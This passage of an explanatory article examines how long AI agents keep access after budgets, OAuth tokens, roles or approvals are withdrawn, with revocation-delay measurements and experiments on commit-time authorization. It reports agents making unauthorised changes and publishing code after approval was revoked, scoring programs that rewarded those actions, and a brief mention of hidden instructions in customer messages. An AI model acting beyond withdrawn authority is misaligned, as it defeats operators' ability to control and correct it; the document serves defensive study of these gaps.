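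### Dividing a limit among servers

When several servers enforce one limit, they need a shared total, which is hard to maintain. LiteLLM's *What Needs Redis* gives the example of four copies of a gateway enforcing a limit of 100 requests a minute. If each copy keeps its own count, agents can make 400 requests a minute. Budgets can overshoot in a similar way when simultaneous requests reach different copies before the database is updated. When a budget is lowered through one copy, the others keep enforcing the old budget until their cached values expire.

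With a single counter, every server checks the same database before each call. This is accurate, but each call has to wait for the check, and the operator has to decide what happens when the database is unreachable. For rate limits, LiteLLM falls back by default to a separate count on each server, which multiplies the limit by the number of servers. It can refuse the requests instead, but this stops agents that are well within their limits.

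A compromise is for each server to keep its own count and combine it with the others' often. LiteLLM's servers combine their counts every hundredth of a second for rate limits. In its tests, with three servers handling 100 requests a second, the number of refusals was off by at most 10.

Another option is to divide the money in advance. The idea goes back to Patrick O'Neil's *escrow method* (1986), in which a database transaction sets aside the quantity it may need from a shared total, so other transactions can use the rest without waiting. Similarly, a central service can give each of four regions $25 of a $100 limit. Each region then checks payments against its own share without contacting the others. The total can't exceed $100, but a region may refuse a $30 payment even when the others have plenty left.

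Lowering a divided limit requires every region to reduce its share. Suppose each of four regions has spent $5 of its $25 share, and the operator lowers the total from $100 to $60. The central service tells every region to reduce its share to $15. Until a region confirms, the central service has to count that region's full $25 as spendable. If three confirm and the fourth is unreachable, the total could still reach $70.

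The central service can make up for this by cutting the three reachable regions' limits further, to a combined $35. The total is then at most $60 if the fourth region spends everything it has. With two regions unreachable, the other two must stop at the $5 each has already spent. With three unreachable, the total could reach $80, and the central service can't enforce the new limit until at least one of them responds.

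A region can't reduce its share below what it has already spent or reserved, so, like a single gateway, it may have to choose between honouring and cancelling reservations. When moving $10 from one region to another, the central service should wait for the first region to confirm that it has given up the money before adding it to the second. Otherwise, both regions may spend the same $10.

Giving each share an expiry time stops an unreachable region from spending indefinitely, provided the region's clock is accurate. But the central service has no record of how much the region spent before its share expired, so it has to treat the full $25 as spent until the region reports back. If the region spent only $5, the other $20 then becomes available again.

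## How long does an agent keep access after a token or scope is withdrawn?

After an operator withdraws a permission, services may keep accepting the agent's requests for seconds, hours or more than a day, depending on how they check permissions. The operator has to measure the remaining risk in time, because a permission has no balance to run down.

Many online services handle permissions through OAuth, a family of standards from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). An *authorisation server*, or issuer, gives the agent's software an *access token*, a string that the software attaches to each request. The service receiving the request uses the token and its scopes to decide what the agent may do. Access tokens usually expire within minutes or hours. The software can then send the issuer a longer-lasting *refresh token* to get a new access token without asking a person for approval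 again.

An operator usually withdraws access by changing a record at the issuer. The agent's next request may still succeed, because the service that receives it may not check that record.

### Two ways to check a token

*OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) distinguishes two styles of access token. A *self-contained* token lists its own scopes and expiry time and carries the issuer's digital signature. A service can check the token without contacting the issuer, so it can accept the token even after the operator has withdrawn it or one of its scopes. A *handle* refers to a record that the issuer keeps, so the service has to contact the issuer to check what the handle permits.

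If the operator withdraws access 12 minutes after the agent receives a self-contained token that lasts an hour, the token still works for another 48 minutes. At ten requests a minute, the agent can make 480 more requests.

In the worst case, the agent keeps access for slightly longer than an hour. The withdrawal takes some time, p, to reach all of the issuer's servers, and the agent's software can refresh its token just before the withdrawal reaches the last one. The new token lasts for its full lifetime, T, so the revision window can be as long as p + T.

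When a token is a handle that the service must check with the issuer, the service may store the issuer's last answer for a while instead of checking at every request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), which sets out how a service makes these checks, allows this but warns that a revoked token can keep working in the meantime. If a withdrawal takes time p to reach the issuer, and the service checks just before it arrives and reuses the answer for time c, the agent can keep access for as long as p + c.

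The two formulas match because a self-contained token is a remembered permission check that the agent carries. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about remembered checks applies to both.

The table compares four designs for 1,000 agents that each send ten requests a minute to one service. It assumes that a withdrawal takes five seconds to reach the issuer's servers.

| Token design | Longest revision window | Requests one agent can make in that time | Requests to the issuer per hour |
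|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-contained, lasts 1 hour | 60 min 5 s | about 600 | 1,000 |
| Self-contained, lasts 5 minutes | 5 min 5 s | about 50 | 12,000 |
| Handle, answer kept for 30 seconds | 35 s | about 6 | 120,000 |
| Handle, looked up at every request | 5 s | about 1 | 600,000 |

Shortening token lifetimes is the simplest improvement, but tokens must then be refreshed more often. Microsoft tried this and found that it made its products less reliable "without eliminating risks". It also doesn't offer lookups, which check the token with its issuer on every call. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), a post about tests by the security firm ERNW, Microsoft considers these extra requests too much overhead.

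A company can vary how long it caches token lookups depending on what the agent is doing. It could reuse a result for 30 seconds when an agent reads a calendar, but look up the token every time the agent makes a payment. Richer suggests that highly sensitive services turn off caching entirely.

Lookups also make it easier to narrow an agent's rights. The issuer's response can list the token's current scopes, so the issuer could remove "issue refunds" and leave the other scopes working. This requires the issuer to include the scope field, which the standard makes optional, and the service to act on it. A self-contained token is signed, like a payment mandate, so the operator has to replace the whole token to narrow its scopes.

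### What revoking a token does

OAuth's revocation standard is of limited use in an emergency because the application that holds the token has to send the request. The issuer accepts the request only for a token that it issued to that application. Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the standard mainly so that an application can cancel tokens it no longer needs, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls it. An operator who doesn't control the agent's software has to revoke access through the issuer's own settings.

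How long the agent keeps access also depends on which token she revokes. If she revokes only the access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token valid, and the agent's software can use it to get another access token seconds later. If she revokes the refresh token, the standard recommends that the issuer also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same grant. The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens.

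Even an issuer that follows the recommendation can't stop a service from accepting a self-contained token if the service never checks with the issuer. Insinuator gives an example from Entra ID, Microsoft's system for managing sign-ins and permissions. If an administrator suspects an attack, disables an account and revokes its refresh tokens, an access token the attacker already holds can still work for up to 90 minutes.

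When the issuer reports that a revocation succeeded, it has nothing more to do, but the agent may still have access. The issuer sends the same reply when the token was invalid to begin with, so a mistyped token also produces it. Lodderstedt and colleagues add that some servers may learn of a revocation later than others, and those servers may still be accepting the token.

An IETF draft proposed a list of revoked tokens that services could download regularly. A service that downloaded the list every minute could keep accepting a revoked token for about a minute, plus the time the issuer took to update the list. The draft expired without becoming a standard, according to Insinuator.

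### Signals from the issuer

The issuer can also notify services when something changes. The OpenID Foundation, a standards group, developed the Shared Signals Framework for sending these notifications, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the ones about access. The revision window for a token is then its remaining life or the signal's delay, whichever is shorter.

Microsoft built *continuous access evaluation* (CAE) on CAEP. When an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra ID notifies services such as Exchange, Microsoft's email system. Exchange then refuses the user's current token and tells the client software to request a new one, which lets Entra ID apply its policies again. Microsoft aims for a response in near real time but warns that it can take up to 15 minutes.

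ERNW measured how long four Microsoft services kept accepting tokens from user accounts after access was withdrawn. It sent a request every ten seconds until the service refused it, and ran each test three times. SharePoint and Teams mostly stopped accepting tokens within 10 to 40 seconds, while Exchange often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs reach data across Microsoft's services, took anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes for the same event. Rules about network location took effect immediately in every test. ERNW acknowledges that three runs are too few to establish a maximum, but all of the measured delays were much shorter than an hour.

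Because CAE signals withdrawals faster, Microsoft lets some CAE tokens last up to 28 hours, which it says makes applications more stable "without affecting security posture". Whether security is unaffected depends on how often a withdrawal fails to produce a signal. Suppose signals take one minute and withdrawals come at random times. Without a signal, a 28-hour token keeps working for another 14 hours on average, compared with 30 minutes for a one-hour token. If more than about 3.5% of withdrawals produce no signal, agents keep access longer on average with 28-hour tokens than with one-hour tokens and no signals at all.

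Microsoft's Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE), which lets a service reject a token before it expires, may not apply to many withdrawals. ERNW obtained readable tokens for 740 of Microsoft's own services, and only 33 of these supported CAE. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, which holds passwords and encryption keys, were not among them. Only 7 of the 33 issued the longer-lived tokens, which limits how long access can last after a withdrawal. Client software also has to request a CAE token each time, and ERNW found that Microsoft's own applications often didn't. Unless a refresh token is tied to a particular device, a thief who steals it can request an ordinary access token, which CAE signals don't revoke.

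The events that trigger a signal are mostly ones that cut someone off completely, such as deleting or disabling an account, resetting its password or revoking its sessions. Removing a role isn't on Microsoft's list, and ERNW didn't test whether it has any effect. An operator who removes only one right may therefore get no signal. CAEP itself includes a message for a change in a token's claims, so the gap seems to be in Microsoft's implementation.

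### What this means for agents

An agent that acts on behalf of a user gets tokens in the user's name, so the events above apply to it. An agent with its own identity has less protection. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, CAE for the identities of programs works only for requests to Microsoft Graph. It is triggered when someone disables or deletes the identity, or when Microsoft rates it as high risk.

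An operator can manually raise an application's risk rating. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) describes a command that marks the application's identity as compromised, which makes Entra ID revoke its access, but only if the application's tokens support Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE). A separate policy can then stop the application from signing in again.

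Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* says that a disabled agent can't get new tokens, but it doesn't say what happens to the tokens the agent already has. Microsoft treats disabling a program's identity as a continuous access evaluation (CAE) event, and it logs a new agent as a new program identity, so disabling an agent may send a signal to Graph. For any other service, the operator should assume that existing tokens will work until they expire.

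Revocation is worth checking even on Graph. michev.info's *Some ramblings around Continuous access evaluation, support for Graph and service principals* describes a test in which requests to Graph still worked up to 24 hours after Entra ID issued the token, although the tester had deleted the program's identity. The token had the long lifetime and internal marker of a CAE token, so the revocation signal either never arrived or had no effect. This was one test, and Microsoft may have changed the system since.

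ERNW's remedy for 28-hour tokens is to set how often users must sign in, which brings the lifetime back to 60 to 90 minutes. But Microsoft says this setting doesn't apply to agent identities, because agents don't sign in interactively. Location rules, the only control that took effect immediately in every ERNW test, don't apply to agent identities either.

Agents that use API keys bypass these controls. Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* warns that Entra ID is not involved in these requests, so the operator has to revoke the key at the service that issued it.

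### Changing a role instead of a token

An operator can also leave the token in place and change the role or group that gives the agent its rights. A service that checks roles at each request can apply the change before the token expires, but it often reads a copy of the roles that takes time to update. The typical delays shown here come from Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, an answer on the support forum Microsoft Q&A, and Microsoft's documentation.

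| Change | Documented delay |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud: edit an access policy | Usually 2 minutes, possibly 7 or longer |
| Google Cloud: change who belongs to a group | Minutes to hours |
| Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform: add or remove a role | Up to 10 minutes |
| Azure: change the role or group of a managed identity | Several hours |
| Entra ID: change a group or access policy | Up to a day, or 2 hours for some policy updates |
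| Azure DevOps: delete a user account, without CAE | Up to an hour |

A *managed identity* is a login that Azure manages for a program, so that developers don't have to store its password. Azure caches information about these identities for around 24 hours, so permission changes can take that long to apply. CAE doesn't support managed identities, so an operator can't rely on a CAE signal to shorten the wait.

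Google qualifies its figures with "or longer", so they aren't firm limits. They still suggest that when access must be cut urgently, it is better to edit the agent's access policy directly than to remove the agent from a group.

For users, Microsoft recommends a quicker method, which is to change the group or policy and then revoke the user's sessions. The user's software then has to request new tokens, and Entra ID applies the new rules when it issues them. If the operator revokes the sessions before changing the rules, an agent working for that user may get a new token with all its old rights.

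### When the agent has both the old rights and the new ones

Suppose a company moves an agent from paying suppliers to preparing customer reports. The agent's old token lets it make payments, and its new one lets it export customer data. The company avoids giving one agent both rights, because that agent could use bank details from an export to set up a fraudulent payment. At 2:00 p.m., the issuer stops renewing the old token and gives the agent the new one. The old token expires at 2:40 p.m., so the agent can both make payments and export customer data for 40 minutes.

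This is the equivalent of the N + M overrun in token allowances. The agent's rights should always fit within either the old grant or the new one, but here it has the rights from both at once. It might use both without intending fraud, for example by following instructions hidden in a customer's message.

The services themselves are unlikely to refuse the agent's requests, because each one receives a valid token. In Entra ID, each token is for one service, so an agent that uses two services typically has two tokens with different permissions. The payment service receives a payment token, and the customer database receives an export token.

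Moving the agent between groups can create the same overlap. According to Google Cloud, adding someone to a group takes effect faster than removing them. If the operator removes the agent from the payments group and adds it to the reports group at the same time, the agent will probably get the new rights before it loses the old ones.

The operator can prevent the overlap by making the changes in this order:

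1. Withdraw the right to make payments, and stop the issuer from renewing the old token.
2. Confirm that the payment service no longer accepts the old token.
3. Grant the right to export customer data.

The agent can't do either job between steps 1 and 3. That wait is 40 minutes in the example, but would be about five with five-minute tokens. Any right that appears in both grants, such as reading the company calendar, can stay in place. If the agent's work isn't urgent, the operator could also wait until the old token is about to expire before starting.

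The second step is the hard one, because the issuer's success reply doesn't show that the payment service has stopped accepting the token. The operator could send the service a harmless request with the old token, as ERNW did, and wait for a refusal, but a large service has many servers, and some may still accept a token that another refuses. It is safer to wait until the token expires or, for a handle, until the longest possible window has passed. She also has to check for payments that the service accepted earlier but hasn't yet made, because these can go ahead without a valid token.

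If an agent works through a user account, disabling the whole account to force the change could leave the agent idle long after its old token has stopped working. Microsoft warns that when an administrator disables a user and then enables them again, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognise the account, and Exchange takes 35 to 40 minutes.

The operator could avoid the interruption if both services read the same up-to-date record at every request, because an atomic edit could then replace "make payments" with "export customer data". If either service caches its last answer or reads an outdated copy of the record, the two permissions can overlap again.

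### The "new enemy" problem

Making changes in the right order isn't always enough, because the changes may not reach services in that order. Google engineers described this problem in a 2019 paper on Zanzibar, the system that checks permissions for Google products such as Drive and YouTube. Zanzibar keeps copies of its permission records around the world, and some copies are slightly behind others.

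Suppose an operator removes an agent from a folder's access list, then tells a colleague that the folder is safe to use. The colleague adds a file of staff salaries. When the agent requests the file, the service checks a copy of the list from before the removal and lets the agent read the file, even though the agent never had permission to read the folder while the file was in it. The paper calls this the "new enemy" problem.

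If an operator removes an agent from a folder but the change takes effect late, the agent may be able to read a salary file that a colleague added only because the agent had been removed. This is worse than the agent reading the folder's old files for another ten seconds, because it could already read those files before the removal.

Zanzibar solves this with a *consistency token*, which Google calls a zookie. A zookie contains a timestamp and doesn't give anyone access. When the colleague saves the file, the application gets a zookie from Zanzibar and stores it with the file. When someone later tries to read the file, the application sends the zookie to Zanzibar, which must then use permission records at least as recent as the timestamp. The operator removed the agent before the colleague saved the file, so those records include the removal. Zanzibar can still use slightly older records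 for older files, which keeps most checks fast.

The same method could limit the harm from the overlap between payments and exports. If a payment system stored a consistency token with each new invoice, an agent couldn't pay any invoice that arrived after the operator withdrew the agent's right to pay. It could still pay older invoices until the copies were updated. The method works only if the service looks up permissions, so it can't help with a self-contained token that the service accepts without a lookup.

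### Tokens that outlive their task

An agent can also keep rights that nobody has tried to withdraw. The retailer in Luitel's example accepted an order for a shirt because the agent still had a valid token from an approval weeks earlier. *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Permission Model* (2026), an article from Auth0, which sells login and permission software, describes this as a common mistake. A user connects an agent to a customer database for one job, and the agent keeps all of the user's permissions for every later job.

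Auth0 recommends giving the agent a new token for each operation, with only the scopes that operation needs and a lifetime of minutes. A separate program holds the refresh token and checks the company's rules before it requests an access token. In Auth0's example, a customer support agent has no permission to issue refunds until it needs to issue one, and then it gets a token that covers only the customer in question.

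Giving each task its own short-lived token greatly reduces the time a leftover token can work, but an agent that does many short tasks may still have several valid tokens at once. Suppose it starts 20 tasks an hour, each with its own ten-minute token. On average, between three and four tokens are valid at a time, so the agent can have the combined permissions of three or four tasks. Auth0 recommends discarding each token after use, which works if the agent's software does so reliably, but a stolen copy stays valid. OAuth's revocation standard fits here because the software can revoke its own token when the task ends, though the revocation takes effect immediately only if the service looks the token up.

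Auth0 also says that an operator should be able to invalidate tokens already in use when an agent misbehaves. For its own product, it says that revoking a connection immediately prevents the agent from getting new tokens through it, but the article doesn't say that tokens the agent already has stop working. If they keep working, an agent whose tokens last a few minutes could keep access for up to that long.

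Surapani and colleagues propose checking authority whenever an agent uses a tool, instead of relying on a broad credential from the start of the task. The check would cover the particular action, who delegated it and for what purpose. A token's expiry time would then matter less, because a valid token alone would no longer be enough. The drawback, as in the last row of the earlier table, is that every request needs a check. The check can also only be as current as the records it uses.

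During a long task, an agent may also find that it needs a permission it doesn't have. Auth0's system can send a request to a person's phone that names the exact action, such as a $2,000 refund for a particular order. If the person approves, the agent receives a token for that action only. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data, has included a more general procedure since its November 2025 version. The tool's server rejects the agent's request and lists the missing scopes, and the agent's software asks the issuer for a new token that includes them. This broader token can remain valid after the task ends unless the issuer limits it to one step.

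OAuth's core standard, from 2012, also lets software request fewer scopes when it refreshes a token, which can limit the damage if the access token leaks. An operator can't use this to take rights away from an agent, because the refresh token keeps its original scopes and the agent's software can request all of them again at the next refresh.

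## Can an agent's action go through after its approval is withdrawn?

Yes, this can happen even when a service has just checked the approval and found it valid. An approval for one exact action, such as the $2,000 refund in Auth0's example, is about the narrowest grant an operator can give. Even so, the operator may withdraw it at any point while the agent reads the approval, prepares a request and sends it.

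### Where the withdrawal can fall

Suppose ticket 42 in a company's support system is a customer's complaint about a late parcel. A supervisor approves an agent's request to close it. The agent reads the approval and, a few minutes later, sends its request to the ticket service. The service checks the approval and then closes the ticket. What a withdrawal achieves depends on when it arrives:

| When the supervisor withdraws the approval | What happens |
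|---|---|
| Before the agent reads it | The agent may stop by itself, but only the ticket service can make sure |
| After the agent reads it, before the service checks it | The service refuses if it looks up the current approval, but not if it accepts the agent's copy |
| After the service checks it, before the ticket closes | The ticket closes, unless the check and the change are one atomic step |
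| After the ticket closes | The supervisor can only reopen the ticket |

When an action depends on an outside company, it can be too late to stop the action even before it takes effect. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes a system that sends approved requests to providers such as Stripe. Just before sending a request, the system checks the approval again and records the request as submitted, in a single database transaction. Withdrawing approval before this transaction blocks the request. Withdrawing it later prevents further actions but doesn't cancel the submitted request, even if the provider hasn't acted on it yet.

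As with payments, a lost reply can lead to a duplicate action, because the delayed request and its replacement may both go through. Tong and colleagues allow a replacement only when there is evidence that the original request had no effect and a block stops it from arriving later. They tried this 40 times with two real providers and found no duplicates.

### An unchanged ticket doesn't show that the approval stands

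Many services use version numbers to prevent conflicting edits. Each change to a ticket raises its version number, and a request can include a condition such as "only if the ticket is still at version 7". Web requests put this condition in the `If-Match` header. This check, a form of compare-and-set, stops the agent from closing the ticket if the customer has added something since the agent last read it.

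Comparing ticket versions does not detect a withdrawn approval. The withdrawal changes a record in the approval service but leaves the ticket at version 7, so the comparison succeeds and the ticket closes.

Santos-Grueiro tested this with an approval service and a separate ticket service. In 30 requests protected only by `If-Match`, the approval lapsed before the write but the ticket stayed the same, and all 30 writes went through. Reading both services again before the write caught the 15 approvals that had already lapsed, but none of the 15 that lapsed between the second reading and the write. The five language models in the test only copied out a request prepared in advance. The type of check determined the outcome, so the 15 repetitions add little to a single run.

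In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied the opposite case, in which a file or other resource changes after the agent has checked it. They say theirs is the first study of check-to-use gaps in agents built on language models. Their three remedies were rewriting the prompt, monitoring the resource for changes, and merging the tool that checks with the tool that acts. Together, these cut the share of agent runs containing such a gap from 12% to 8%. Monitoring would miss a withdrawn approval unless it also covered the approval record.

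### What the ticket service needs to check

Santos-Grueiro proposes a stricter rule called *commit-time authorization*. At the moment an action commits, the service must have at least one complete and current justification for that exact action. A justification can contain five kinds of evidence:

- **Grant:** a live approval that names the exact action.
- **Binding:** proof that the request about to run matches the approved one, with the same ticket, operation and content.
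- **Premises:** facts the approval relied on, such as the ticket's version.
- **Dependencies:** earlier steps that had to finish first.
- **Eligibility:** confirmation that the request came by a route that is still allowed, for example that nobody has cancelled the part of the job that produced it.

Every policy must require a grant and a binding. The service checks other kinds of facts only if the operator's policy lists them, so it won't check an important fact that the policy leaves out.

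Different services often hold these facts, and a service that checks them one by one can reach the wrong result even when all the evidence is true. Santos-Grueiro's example involves two approvals for the same ticket. A supervisor gives approval 3 when ticket 42 is at version 7. Suppose the customer then adds that the goods arrived damaged, which brings the ticket to version 8. A second supervisor reads the addition, gives approval 4 and then withdraws it, but nobody withdraws approval 3.

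| | Still live? | Given at the current version, 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No, at version 7 |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

If the service checks separately for a live approval and for an approval given at version 8, approval 3 satisfies the first check and approval 4 satisfies the second. The ticket then closes, although no live approval covers closing a complaint about damaged goods. The supervisor who gave approval 3 hadn't seen that complaint, and the supervisor who gave approval 4 had seen it but withdrew her approval.

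To prevent this, each piece of evidence must include the identifier of the justification it belongs to, and the service accepts only a complete set of evidence with the same identifier. Approval 3 then fails because of its version, and approval 4 fails because it was withdrawn, so the ticket stays open.

Santos-Grueiro used the proof checker Lean to prove that a justification accepted under this rule contains a live approval given at the current version. The proof assumes that the services issue evidence honestly and never reuse an identifier. It covers a mathematical model of the system, not the Python code used in the experiments. Mixed justifications are also still partly a theoretical worry, because they appear only in test cases built to include them.

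An action can go through as long as one complete justification for it remains, even if another has lapsed. If two supervisors approve closing version 8 of the ticket and one withdraws, the ticket can still close under the other's approval. An operator who wants to stop an action therefore has to withdraw every approval that covers it, or write a policy that treats any withdrawal as a veto.

### Checking and acting in one step

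Even a complete justification shows only that the action was authorised when the service checked. If the same service holds the approval and the ticket, it can lock both records, check the justification, close the ticket and then release the lock. If the approval is withdrawn before the lock, the service refuses the request. A withdrawal that arrives during the lock is recorded only after the ticket has closed.

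Santos-Grueiro compared atomic checks of the full justification with weaker checks on three small systems: a browser, a ticket service and a workflow with several agents. Each type of check faced 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised actions. Checking the resource just before acting let 9 of the 12 unauthorised actions through, including all three that lost their authority after the check. The atomic checks stopped all 12 and allowed every authorised action.

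*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) reached a similar result with a separate design and many more cases. After an initial check, a program changed the circumstances of 10,302 proposed actions, leaving 4,403 of them invalid. The table shows how many invalid actions each of the four methods let through. All four allowed every valid action.

| What the service checked at the commit | Invalid actions that went through |
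|---|---:|
| Nothing, after the initial check | 4,403 |
| Only that the action was the same | 2,665 |
| Only that the authority was the same | 1,719 |
| Both together | 0 |

The top row couldn't have come out differently, since an early check can't detect a later change. The middle rows are more informative because they show that neither half of the check makes up for the absence of the other. Shu also ran the design on a broader set of 2,560 attacks written by other researchers, and 25% of them succeeded. An atomic check protects only the conditions it includes, and many of those attacks broke rules that the design didn't represent, such as rules about where a piece of data came from.

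### When different services hold the approval and the ticket

A ticket service can lock its own records but not those of a separate approval service. It could check the approval one last time, but the supervisor might withdraw it while the reply is on its way back.

In Santos-Grueiro's solution, the approval service checks the approval and issues a reservation in advance. This reservation sets aside permission for one exact action, rather than money as a budget reservation does. It names the action and the ticket version, and includes an expiry time and a single-use number. The ticket service uses up the reservation in the same atomic step that closes the ticket. It refuses to close the ticket if the reservation has expired, the ticket has changed or an earlier request has used the number.

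The drawback of reservations is that they still work after the approval behind them is withdrawn. In a test with a simulated clock, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 that expired at tick 12. The approval had been withdrawn by tick 11, but the reservation worked until the end of tick 12.

If a withdrawal takes time p to reach the approval service and a reservation lasts for time τ, the revision window can be as long as p + τ, plus a little more if the two services' clocks differ. The same formula applies to a self-contained access token, because both let a service rely on an earlier check. But a token may work for an hour and for any number of requests, while a reservation works only once and can expire in a fraction of a second.

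The shortest practical expiry depends mostly on the software that collects and uses the reservations. When 16 workers shared one process on a desktop computer, the median delay between issuing a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds, and almost none of the workers could use theirs within 100 milliseconds. When each worker had its own process, the median delay fell to about 21 milliseconds. With the same arrangement on cloud machines, about 96% of actions on separate tickets finished within 100 milliseconds, and more than 99% within 300. If the expiry were 300 milliseconds and a withdrawal took five seconds to arrive, the revision window would be about 5.3 seconds, nearly all of it delivery time.

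A longer expiry doesn't help when many agents want to change the same ticket. If 16 of them hold reservations for version 7, the first to act raises the version to 8, so the other 15 fail.

The added delay seems small. Santos-Grueiro's checking program added between 0.17 and 0.63 milliseconds to the initial check, and less than 1 millisecond on average to a complete path of 47 to 57 milliseconds. These figures exclude the time taken by reservations, because the program was compared with a simpler one that issued and used the same reservations. In the one run that timed each stage, checking the approval and issuing a reservation took a little over 30 milliseconds. That is probably closer to the delay for a company that currently makes no such check, and it is still short compared with the seconds a model often takes to choose its next action. The machines were in the same data-centre zone,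 and services farther apart would take longer.

An operator who can't accept even a short delay needs either reservations she can cancel or a commit that both services make together. Permits in *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) also cover one exact action and expire, but the service that carries out the action checks immediately beforehand whether the underlying grant still stands. If someone has withdrawn the grant, the permit no longer works. Santos-Grueiro ran the paper's code and confirmed this, but found that a permit issued at ticket version 7 still worked at version 8.

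Zheng and Yang's prototype acts on a simulated world in one computer's memory and relies on its own record of withdrawals being current. A real ticket service would have to get that record from the approval service, which brings back the original problem. Reservations have also had little testing on this point. Apart from the test with the simulated clock, every withdrawal in Santos-Grueiro's two-service experiments came before the approval service issued the reservation.

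### Flaws in real products

Santos-Grueiro also looked for these failures in published security advisories, which are notices about flaws in software. Seventeen advisories from three agent products fit the criteria, and the makers have fixed all of them. They fall into two classes:

| Class | Advisories |
|---|---:|
| The approval never covered what the agent did | 12 |
| The approval covered it at first, but survived a change that should have ended it | 5 |

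Only one of the 17 advisories involved an operator tightening a policy while an action was waiting. In the other four cases where an approval survived a change, the change was to a file, a setting or the location of a program. So the advisories are better evidence that products record approvals too loosely than that withdrawals arrive too late. Thirteen of the 17 concern the same product, and Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that they show how common such flaws are. A clearer example of a failed withdrawal comes from outside agent software. A version of Jenkins, a tool for building and testing programs, could rerun a script after someone had revoked its approval.

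In the versions that Santos-Grueiro examined, two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and OpenHands, also run approved actions without rereading the approval policy or outside records. In scripted tests, LangChain's standard approval feature applied eight unauthorised changes, three of them after the approver had withdrawn approval. With an added check before the tool ran and another inside the ticket service, none went through.

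The same happened when language models chose the actions. LangChain pauses when an agent requests a change, waits for a person to approve it, and then makes the change. In 23 runs, a record that the approval depended on changed during this process, and LangChain still made all 28 requested changes. The model couldn't have prevented them, because it had no turn between the change to the record and the action.

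### What agents do when they lose their authority

An operator who judges an agent by whether it finishes its tasks could easily miss an unauthorised action. Santos-Grueiro showed this with three customer-service tasks (changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order) from τ-bench, a widely used test of agents. The study added an approval that someone could withdraw, but did not change the test's official scoring program.

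When the approval was withdrawn just before the agent's first change, the five models made 13 unauthorised changes in 15 runs. The scoring program gave full marks for all 13 because it checks only the final state of the shop's database. The agents could not have known about such a late withdrawal, so this is a finding about how people measure agents. In the runs where an agent checked the approval and found it had been withdrawn, it left the order alone.

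A larger experiment tested whether agents notice such changes and what helps them do so. Five models each worked through 18 office-style tasks under 16 conditions, 1,440 runs in all. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the approval or one of those conditions changed. The agent either got no signal, got a notice along with its next result, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often each model completed its task with an unauthorised change when the service didn't itself check whether the approval and conditions still held.

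| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the tool after the change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

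The "no signal" figures make the agents look worse than they are, because in 22 of the 36 runs nothing the agent could read would have revealed the change. The other 14 runs are a fairer test, since rereading the record would have shown the problem. GPT still made unauthorised changes in 8 of those 14, and Sonnet in 9.

A status tool helps an agent only if the agent uses it. GPT looked up the status in almost every run and nearly stopped making unauthorised changes. Sonnet looked it up in a third of its runs and improved much less. With only 36 runs, we can't be certain that the tool helped Sonnet. The 95% intervals for Sonnet's rate of unauthorised changes overlap, at 68% to 92% without a signal and 45% to 75% with the tool.

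Notices worked much better, at least for the three strongest models. An operator who withdraws an approval should probably tell the agent as well as the service, because the agent may then stop work that would otherwise end in a refusal. But a notice only helps if it arrives before the agent sends its request. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorised completions with a notice, the model had sent the final request together with the preparatory one, so the notice came too late. In LangChain's approval process, there may be no point at which a notice could reach the model.

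An operator also can't count on a model to read a warning correctly. In another experiment, the models saw the result of a validity check and then had to either commit or abort, with no chance to look again. Qwen committed 207 of the 215 actions marked as invalid. GPT committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 of the valid ones.

Fable's results need particular caution because Anthropic's service refused 107 of the model's 288 runs in the larger experiment, classing them as cybersecurity requests. The table covers only the runs that got an answer. Each model did each of the 18 tasks only once per condition. The paper is a preprint, and its only author, Santos-Grueiro, wrote both the tasks and the policies.

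When the service did check authority at the commit, no unauthorised change went through. The service and the program that scored the runs applied the same rule, so working code was bound to produce this result. It shows that the code worked as intended in these tests, but not that the rule covers everything an operator would care about.

### After a refusal

Refusing an action can leave an agent stuck or lead it to look for a way around the refusal. In the experiment with office-style tasks, 42 of each model's runs on the protected service left a legitimate way to continue after the change, such as reading the new version of a record or finishing a missing step. GPT found one in 30 of these runs, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable found one in all 29 that Anthropic's service answered. In each model's other 66 runs, the agent had permanently lost its authority, and the right response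 was to stop.

Coding agents did better in a smaller test. They used OpenHands to fix old bugs in Requests, a Python library, and then tried to publish the fixes. The operator's approval for publishing to *production*, the live version, was withdrawn after the agent had read it. When the publishing service checked only that the code repository was in the expected state, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published all 12 of their fixes without approval. The code passed its tests every time, so nothing in the result would have alerted the operator.

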